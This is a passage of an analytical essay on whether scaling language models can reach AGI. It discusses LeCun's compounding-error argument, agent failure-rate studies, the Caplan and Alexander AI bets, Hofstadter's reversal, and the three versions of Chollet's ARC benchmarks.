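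Text also contains more information than the argument allows for. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could in principle discover what Java code does from the unit tests on GitHub, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. But they argued that a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise these tests. GPT-3 learned to add small numbers from the many correct sums in its training text, without anyone equipping it to recognise them.

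In *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the example that if you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a vastly larger language model would never learn it. GPT-4 answered questions of this kind easily the following year. The interview had put the example on the internet by then, but a model doesn't need that example to learn the fact. Stories about spilled drinks, loaded carts and rearranged furniture depend on the same fact, and a model that has learned it will predict them better.

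A model trained only on sequences can learn an accurate representation of a simple world, but it can also predict well with a badly wrong one. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw the board or the rules, yet its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the maps that researchers recovered from them were full of impossible routes.

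LeCun has since put more weight on the quantity of data. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. The text used to train a language model comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much, though it would take a person 170,000 years to read. But raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one second of video closely resembles the next, and LeCun's own proposed design discards most of the detail.

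His claim is stronger for acting in the physical world. In April 2026 he said that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A reporter for Transformer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, whereas language models have been trained on the books on driving and still cannot drive. But Waymo's driving system, which is not a language model and does learn from experience, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Deep learning in general therefore has the weakness of needing far more practice than a person does, and replacing text with sensory data may not fix this.

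### The compounding-error argument

LeCun presented his argument about errors at New York University in March 2023, in a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token, add it to their input and then predict the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

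$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If e is 0.01, the probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000 tokens, or about a page and a half of English. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), preserves the posts in which LeCun made this argument. He added that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive.

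Even if the formula is right, it doesn't imply a wall. An answer has a 50% chance of being correct at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens when the error rate e is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles that length. The argument therefore shows at most that longer reliable answers require lower error rates, and developers can reach any length if they can keep reducing e.

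The formula also depends on assumptions that real systems violate. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in the 2024 interview.

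The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A model could make no errors on nine questions out of ten but get 10% of its tokens wrong on the tenth because it lacks a fact it needs. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but about 90% of its 1,000-token answers would be correct, compared with 0.004% under the formula.

One error can also make later errors more likely. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, quotes a commenter called Razied who agreed with LeCun. Razied's example was a model analysing a chess game. If it wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it continues as if this were true, and its later moves get worse. Razied later tried a game with GPT-4, which played good legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 had. Eventually it lost track of the board and suggested three moves, all illegal.

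The formula's most serious flaw is its assumption that models never recover from a mistake. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance at each step of correcting the mistake. It will then be on the right track about 91% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.11), whether the answer has 1,000 steps or a million. Mistakes that the model later corrects may still remain in the text, which matters for an encyclopaedia article but not for a calculation in which only the last line counts.

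Another commenter on the post pointed out that models already recover this way when they reason in writing, since they can revise a wrong answer after writing it. Razied blamed imitation more than autoregression for the problem. Human text contains few examples of a model's mistakes followed by corrections, and Razied thought a sufficient collection would have to be many times larger than the internet. With reinforcement learning, a reasoning model still writes one token at a time, but it can get around this shortage by practising on its own attempts, including the mistakes.

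The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much error correction can achieve. Even if each line were a single token, a process with no correction would need an error rate below one in 25 million to have an even chance of getting every line right. Alpöge and Claude did not need that accuracy, because Lean rejects invalid steps and the model can try again. Miranda had proposed comparing models with and without such a checker but reported no results, and the Riemann proof is one success, not a controlled comparison. Still, the proof is very hard to reconcile with the claim that long autoregressive output must fail. The argument is stronger for work that nothing checks, such as a long report on an obscure subject.

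LeCun has not withdrawn the claim. In September 2025 he told a New York University seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", the trade site PPC Land reported.

### Ord's half-life for AI agents

A milder version of the argument may apply to agents, which are models that carry out long jobs by using tools. METR, a research organisation, tests agents on tasks in software and related fields and records how long each task takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

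$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step fails the whole task, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

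Ord did not conclude that agents were doomed, because their failure rate was falling. METR had found that h, the length of task that agents complete half the time, doubled about every seven months. At that pace, Ord calculated, the length they complete 99% of the time would reach any given value about four years after h did. He cautioned that the pattern might not hold outside METR's 170 tasks.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea that the failure rate is constant. A more flexible curve replaces t/h in his formula with (t/h)^k. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that every model had a k significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had about 0.37. The table shows how much this changes the predictions.

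| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a task of length 2h | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a task of length 4h | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task at 80% success | h/3 | h/7 |
| Longest task at 99% success | h/70 | h/1,200 |

Very long tasks look more achievable than they did in 2025, but near-perfect reliability looks further away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured results fall between the two columns, with a task length of 59 minutes at 50% success and about a quarter of that, 15 minutes, at 80%. The figures for 99% success are very uncertain. Ord notes that another curve fitted the data slightly better and gave a 99% task length 20 times as long.

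The revised reading also has a problem, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote in 2025. METR's tasks differ in difficulty, and if an agent has a constant failure rate within each task but a higher rate on some tasks than on others, the combined results will look as if failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of success against task length can distinguish this effect from a real fall in the failure rate within tasks, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This suggests that success depends more on whether an agent has what a particular task requires than on whether random slips accumulate.

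Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task. If anything, they seemed to rise for five leading models in METR's older data, as they would if errors compounded. But the same pattern would appear if a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs for it. The result also depends on several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. Zhao wrote the preprint alone, with AI assistants doing much of the mathematics. Running agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task would help settle the question.

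### What the new design would be

LeCun wants to build AI around a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An agent could use one to compare possible actions before choosing. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also asked for lasting memory, planning, reasoning and control built in from the start.

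LeCun proposes an architecture called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). A video generator predicts every pixel of the next frame, including unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. JEPA compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts only how that description will change. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, could follow commands to move objects it had not seen before.

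After leaving Meta, LeCun started AMI Labs to develop the idea, and the company has raised over $1 billion. Larger-scale results are some way off. Oliver Cameron, who runs a different world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". LeCun predicted in April 2026 that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. He gave a date but did not say what would convince them.

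Other researchers want less drastic changes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who also argued that pretraining as practised would end, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI founding member, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can't be told something once and build on it from then on, as a new employee can. Karpathy considered the problem difficult but solvable, and did not call language models a dead end. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

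People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as evidence that most experts share these doubts. In its March 2025 report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, mostly academics. The question didn't cover timing, so a researcher who expected AGI within five years, after one more discovery, could have been among the 76%. It is also unclear whether later additions, such as more reinforcement learning, count as current approaches.

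### Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander examined the common argument that AGI is far off because language models can't become AGI. He accepted the premise about language models for the sake of argument and asked how long the missing idea would take to arrive.

He estimated the wait for the next big advance using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Language models and the transformer, the network design behind them, appeared in 2017, so he expected another advance of that size in about nine years. He dated modern deep learning, a larger advance, to 2010, so he expected another of that size in about sixteen years. He gave a 25% chance that the smaller advance would come within three years, and the same chance that the larger one would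 come within five. He noted that many people who think language models will be enough expect AGI within that time too.

These figures match a standard version of the rule, in which the chance of waiting more than x years is T/(T + x). It also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another transformer and more than 48 years for another deep learning revolution. Alexander mentions the rule's heavy tail but gives only the early dates.

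The rule would have done badly in the past. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1970 would have expected the next big advance around 1973 and put the chance of a wait until 2010 at only 7%. Alexander answers that AI now has far more researchers and that AI systems will soon help them, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. The later gaps on his list are shorter, at seven, five and two years, which fits his argument. But lists like this usually include smaller advances as they approach the present, and he doesn't consider chatbots or chain-of-thought reasoning as important as the transformer.

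His estimate also depends on how large the missing advance is, which the critics disagree about. Continual learning might be an addition to existing models, while LeCun's plan changes the training data, the objective and how the system chooses its actions. If AGI needs two separate discoveries, as Hassabis thinks possible, the estimate has to allow for the time each one takes.

Alexander also argued that a new idea would produce results quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies already have the computers to do that. This argument is convincing for a design that can learn from existing data, but world models need material such as first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text. Start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry to supply it.

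He predicted that if scaling ever stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying out ideas they already had, and progress would continue "from wherever it left off". Companies and investors are pursuing new ideas. Besides AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn from experience without human data. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. But if Cameron's comparison with GPT-2 is right, world models would start well behind today's language models, and nobody knows how quickly they would catch up.

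## Two bets and Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

LeCun has not said what result would make him give up his objection to language models. Two other doubters each agreed on a test in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan bet that AI would not soon do well on his exams, and a blog reader called Vitor bet Scott Alexander that image generators would keep getting their instructions wrong. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made no bet but said publicly in 2023 that some of his central beliefs had proved wrong.

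### Caplan's midterm

Late in 2022, Alex Tabarrok told Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT that autumn's midterm in labour economics. He predicted a C-minus, the grade he normally gives students who repeat slogans without much comprehension. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, as he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

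Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, expected much better results soon and was willing to bet on it. Caplan published their terms in *AI Bet!* in January 2023:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.
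- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an earlier one.

Caplan based his argument on the record of new technologies in general, not on how language models work. He wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. One reader objected that someone who reasons this way will always predict failure and be right 95% of the time, but will miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore.

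OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and another reader ran the same midterm through it. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, well above the 60 needed for an A and enough for fourth place in the class. On a question about what the economist Paul Krugman had argued, the score rose from 2 out of 10 to full marks. On the effect of inflation on the minimum wage, it rose from 6 out of 20 to 17. GPT-4 still got some basic economics wrong. Asked whether mechanics' wages must rise if the government licenses them without improving their work, it said no, as ChatGPT had. (They must, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics and demand does not fall.)

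Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "base rates have clearly failed me." He would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam is an independent coin toss between an A and a B, the AI has a 7 in 64 chance of getting at least five As in six exams, so under that forecast Caplan had about an 89% chance of winning. After seeing GPT-4's answers, he put his chance at 10 to 15%, which corresponds to about a 90% chance of the AI getting an A on each exam.

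He did not concede, and the bet runs until 2029. The 2023 result settled only his forecast of how fast the grades would improve. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded GPT-4's answers himself and also gave them an A, but said he was not yet sure that current AI could win the bet.

One obvious explanation for the grade was that GPT-4 might have seen the midterm in training, since Caplan had published it with model answers in January. Friends assured him that the training data was older than that, but he also gave GPT-4 his latest undergraduate exam. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he introduced the result with the Gospel story of Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, and an A started at 50. This result was hard to explain away, because Caplan had written the questions,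 set the grading scale and graded the exam himself. Any bias would probably have been against the AI, since he had money and a public prediction at stake.

Caplan's view of AI's economic importance changed much less. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he bet Barnett that world output would not rise more than 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043. He made a third bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. To quadruple in twenty years, output would have to grow by about 7% a year. At these stakes, Caplan can expect to make money only if he thinks the chance of either happening is below one in six. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compared AI to electricity and the internet,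 which took decades to have their full effect.

Caplan dropped a forecast and admitted that his method had failed, but he kept the theory that AI will transform the economy slowly, if at all. Keeping it is defensible, because an A on an exam is weak evidence about growth. A reader had pointed out before GPT-4 existed that passing exams has little economic value in itself. But the A does weaken the general argument from base rates, because Caplan had used that argument to predict exam grades and was proved wrong within three months.

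### Alexander's five pictures

Alexander's bet was about compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. In 2022 he used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to design stained-glass windows. The program usually drew the things he named but mixed up how they were related. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, it once drew a creature that was half woman and half raven.

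He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, and that it would take a few months of research. Vitor replied that the failure showed the lack of an internal model of the world. He called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning that it would be as hard as building general intelligence, and offered to bet. They agreed to give five prompts to the best image model available on 1 June 2025:

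1. Stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox, and the fox is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

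The model would make ten images for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Because Imagen would not draw people, he had asked for robots instead. He accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer, reasoning that the change had made the prompt harder.

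Many readers disagreed, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail or some kind of globe, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. In a separate comparison, raters who didn't know which model had made which picture slightly preferred DALL-E 2's farmers to Imagen's, although Alexander had failed DALL-E 2's and passed Imagen's. He was judging his own bet, knew the prompt, and had seen what he hoped to see. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

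| Date of test | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

Optimists made the larger forecasting error along the way. The 85 people who answered Metaculus's *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) collectively put the chance at 90%, and the answer was no. DALL-E 3 had managed the cat and farmer prompts but still left the bell off the llama's tail. A year later, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, counted four prompts as passed, while Alexander accepted only three. Either score would have won, but he had not been able to reach Surge AI's founder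 for a ruling, so he let the bet continue.

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, before the bet's deadline, and on 1 June it got all five prompts right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that the basketball counted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) announced the result in July. Vitor also conceded, but he complained that Alexander had slightly altered the terms and made all his public announcements about the bet without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that he had behaved badly and apologised.

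The fixed prompts, late deadline and outside judge made this outcome hard to reinterpret, and the score of five left room for minor disputes. But the bar was low. In a 2022 comment on a post by Marcus, Vitor said he had realised soon after making the bet that counting only the best of ten images made the AI's job too easy. A model that drew each scene correctly just one time in fifteen would have had about an even chance of winning. Vitor still thought a sloppy bet was useful, because it forced people to state their intuitions in a form that could turn out false.

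Marcus accepted the result but rejected the conclusion. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he wrote that a developer can train a model to handle any known set of prompts without giving it the general ability. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed all four times.

Memorised prompts are a poor explanation for GPT-4o's success. Alexander replied that the model did as well on new prompts of similar difficulty, and Marcus himself reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Marcus's harder examples show that the ability had limits, as Alexander had already found with a fox in lipstick that was supposed to hold a basketball, read a newspaper and carry a raven with a key. Alexander compared the failure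 to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove this.

Vitor had originally claimed that following such prompts required general intelligence. GPT-4o followed them, and few people thought it was generally intelligent, so the result counted against his claim. He could still say that success on five prompts was not a true solution, and he did not concede his wider view that these systems lack a model of the world. Marcus also kept his theory, and predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, the deadline of his pending bet with Brundage. The result doesn't fully support Alexander's theory either. He had expected to win within a few months but needed nearly three years, and the bet's terms did not distinguish between a model that was only larger and one that was also designed differently. OpenAI described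 GPT-4o's generator as natively multimodal and built into the language model itself.

### Hofstadter's reversal

Hofstadter, of Indiana University, is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds could arise from systems that represent themselves. He had long held that machines could in principle think but were nowhere near doing so.

In "The Shallowness of Google Translate", published in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, Hofstadter tested a translation program that had recently switched to deep learning. One test sentence described a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car, and his towels and her towels. In French, *sa voiture* means both "his car" and "her car", so a good translator has to mark the difference another way. Google Translate produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the distinction. Hofstadter then wrote a French version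 that made the owners' sexes explicit, and the program translated it into English as "his own car and his own car". He concluded that the program processed words without having any ideas about couples or cars, and that even vastly more text would not change this.

He made a similar case against GPT-3 in *The Economist* in June 2022. He and a friend had asked it nonsensical questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. It answered October 2016. It also said that fried eggs usually eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

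GPT-3 did give these bad answers, but he was wrong to think they showed that it could not tell sense from nonsense. In 2020 Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had shown that GPT-3 could pick out many nonsense questions if the prompt told it to answer them with "yo be real". Without such an instruction, it tended to answer in the spirit of the question.

A year after the *Economist* article, Hofstadter told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in a podcast interview that his core beliefs about the world were collapsing, and that he found this traumatic. He listed chess, Go, translation, answering difficult questions and writing poetry as goals that had once seemed unreachable and that AI had reached at an accelerating pace. He now expected AI to eclipse humanity soon, but wavered between five years, twenty years and having no idea when.

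Hofstadter changed his expected date, and he also at least partly abandoned a theory, which neither Caplan nor Vitor had done. He had believed that deep thought required loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, but the networks behind language models pass signals in one direction to produce each word. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network, and that this showed he was naive. He also wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had supposed when he wrote his books.

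A language model's output feeds back into it as it writes, and Hofstadter could have saved his theory by calling this the loop he had been asking for. Instead he treated the models' performance as evidence against his view, though he did not welcome the conclusion. He had written in 2018 that the idea of machines replacing human translators frightened and revolted him, and Melanie Mitchell, a former student of his, recounts in her 2019 book on AI that he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he was terrified of what AI might do. His admission is more credible because it went against his hopes, but it is still one man's judgement of the systems he had seen and was not based on any test.

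Hofstadter still did not admire what the models wrote. In July 2023 he wrote another article for *The Atlantic*, about an essay that GPT-4 had produced for a reader, in Hofstadter's voice, explaining why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the essay a travesty from top to bottom. The true story, he explained, began when he came across a short popular book on Gödel's proof as a teenager.

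## François Chollet's ARC puzzles and their three versions

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, wrote a set of puzzles that anyone could give to a model, whereas Hofstadter judged AI by his own impression of the systems he had seen. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and until late 2024 language models failed nearly all of them. Chollet took this as evidence that scaling gave models more skills without making them more intelligent. Models have since done well on the original puzzles and on two later versions that he and his colleagues made harder for models.

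### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills on unknown tasks. In everyday terms, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, this means how quickly a system can learn something new. (ARC Prize is the foundation that now runs the tests.) Skill alone is a poor measure on this view, because a developer can buy it with enough practice data or by building in the answers. For a single task, Chollet's formula has roughly this form:

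$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Under Chollet's definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. The full definition averages over many tasks and measures its terms using program lengths that nobody can calculate exactly, so the puzzles serve as a practical substitute.

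Chollet called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. A puzzle consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. Two to six pairs of grids show an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new input. Here is an easy invented example, with five-by-five grids on a black background:

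- In the first pair, three red cells form an L near the top, with a single blue cell below them. In the output the blue cell has gone, and the red L rests on the bottom row.
- In the second pair, a bar of four green cells crosses the middle, and two yellow cells touch each other above it. In the output only the green bar remains, on the bottom row.
- The new input has a two-by-two blue square in the top left corner and a column of three red cells on the right.

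The rules "keep the red shape" and "keep the highest shape" both fit the first pair but not the second. "Keep the largest shape and let it fall" fits both pairs. The answer is therefore a blue square in the bottom left corner and nothing else.

Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising one is little help with the next. The designers tried to require only abilities that people have from early childhood, such as counting, basic geometry and expecting objects to persist. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that a solver needs no language or facts about the world.

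### What Chollet said in 2024, and o3

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for a solution. ARC Prize advertised the puzzles as "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI" and said even children mastered them quickly. The best AI score had risen only from 20% to 34% since 2019, and ARC Prize thought progress was slowing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet that year why the best language model would not master the test within a year. Chollet answered that this was an empirical question, but he doubted that language models or scaling could do it alone, and he thought that existing methods had reached a plateau. He also claimed, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He meant that language models had drawn funding away from other designs. He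 was estimating lost time and did not say when he expected AGI. He also set no deadline for his doubt about ARC, although the task was clear.

OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, in December. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced Chollet's summary of the results. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. An early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI used 172 times as much computation. The 75.7% run cost about $200 a puzzle. If the cost rose in proportion to the computation, the 87.5% run cost about $34,000.

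Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. Predictions that language models would stay on the plateau had failed within the year, but the result's effect on Chollet's own theory is less clear. ARC Prize (2025) described o3 as a language model combined with a "reasoning synthesis engine", which would make it close to the combination of deep learning and program synthesis that Chollet had recommended to Patel. In program synthesis, software searches for a program that turns each example input into its output. Because Chollet had named this addition in advance, he can argue more credibly than most critics that the design had changed. But o3 still wrote its reasoning one token at a time, and whether that amounts to a search for programs is a matter of interpretation.

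A high score on these puzzles is also weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seemed in 2024. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. In September 2026 Cognizant reported training a tiny model of 75 million parameters on only ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles (the o3 scores above come from a different set), and the whole job took a little over four hours on one processor. The model can't do anything else, and by Chollet's definition this is skill gained through practice. The same model solved only about 17% of the puzzles in the second version of the test.

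### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and renamed the original version ARC-AGI-1. The format stayed the same, but many of the new puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the examples. ARC Prize wanted to make the puzzles harder for reasoning models without making them relatively harder for people. Language models without reasoning scored 0%, and reasoning models scored in the single digits.

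Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom Willison (2025) quotes, said that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. A model that scored 70% would therefore beat the average person while failing puzzles that some people can solve.

The released o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team in that year's competition, which limited entrants' computation, reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Companies with larger budgets did better. At the end of the year, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle. A system from Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers reached 54% for $30 a puzzle. By mid-2026, models were scoring around 80% for a few dollars or less, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

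Chollet suspected that some of this came from targeted practice. He believed that OpenAI had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2025 on generating ARC-like puzzles and training on them, according to an article that forum users wjfox and funkervogt shared in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", meaning trying to guess every possible puzzle in advance. A transcript of Gemini 3's reasoning is some evidence that models had been trained on the format. The input gave each colour only as a number, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This shows that its training included ARC puzzles, though not that it included the hidden ones. If a developer can cover an unpublished set of puzzles by generating similar ones, the puzzles were less novel than their designers had hoped.

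By late 2025 Chollet was making a narrower claim about scaling. In the abstract of his NeurIPS conference talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he thought simply enlarging models had reached its limit and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. Gains from reasoning models counted against his 2024 doubt about language models in general, but they don't contradict this narrower claim.

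A small experiment supports his interest in program search. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a purely symbolic program that looks for the shortest rule explaining the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the winning entry from 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. So explicit search is cheap and can improve another system's score. GPT-5.6 Sol's far higher score suggests that engineers don't have to build search in by hand.

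### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static grids with short, turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and says people can solve every game.

Scores depend on the number of actions as well as on success. In the scoring rule that eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* describes, a model that completes a level gets

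$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model used. Taking ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1%, and taking half as many earns no bonus. A critic with the username scaling01 argued that ARC Prize had designed the method to produce low scores, and complained that the baseline was the second-best first-time player instead of an average one. The squaring does make small scores hard to read, since 1% could mean slow success everywhere or quick success almost nowhere. But the models really were stuck. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, as OpenAI acknowledged that July.

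The best score at ARC-AGI-3's launch was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two leading models. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for such a capable model. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at its launch in September, though OpenAI advertised 99.9%.

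### Why Astra has two scores

Both figures come from ARC Prize, which ran the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

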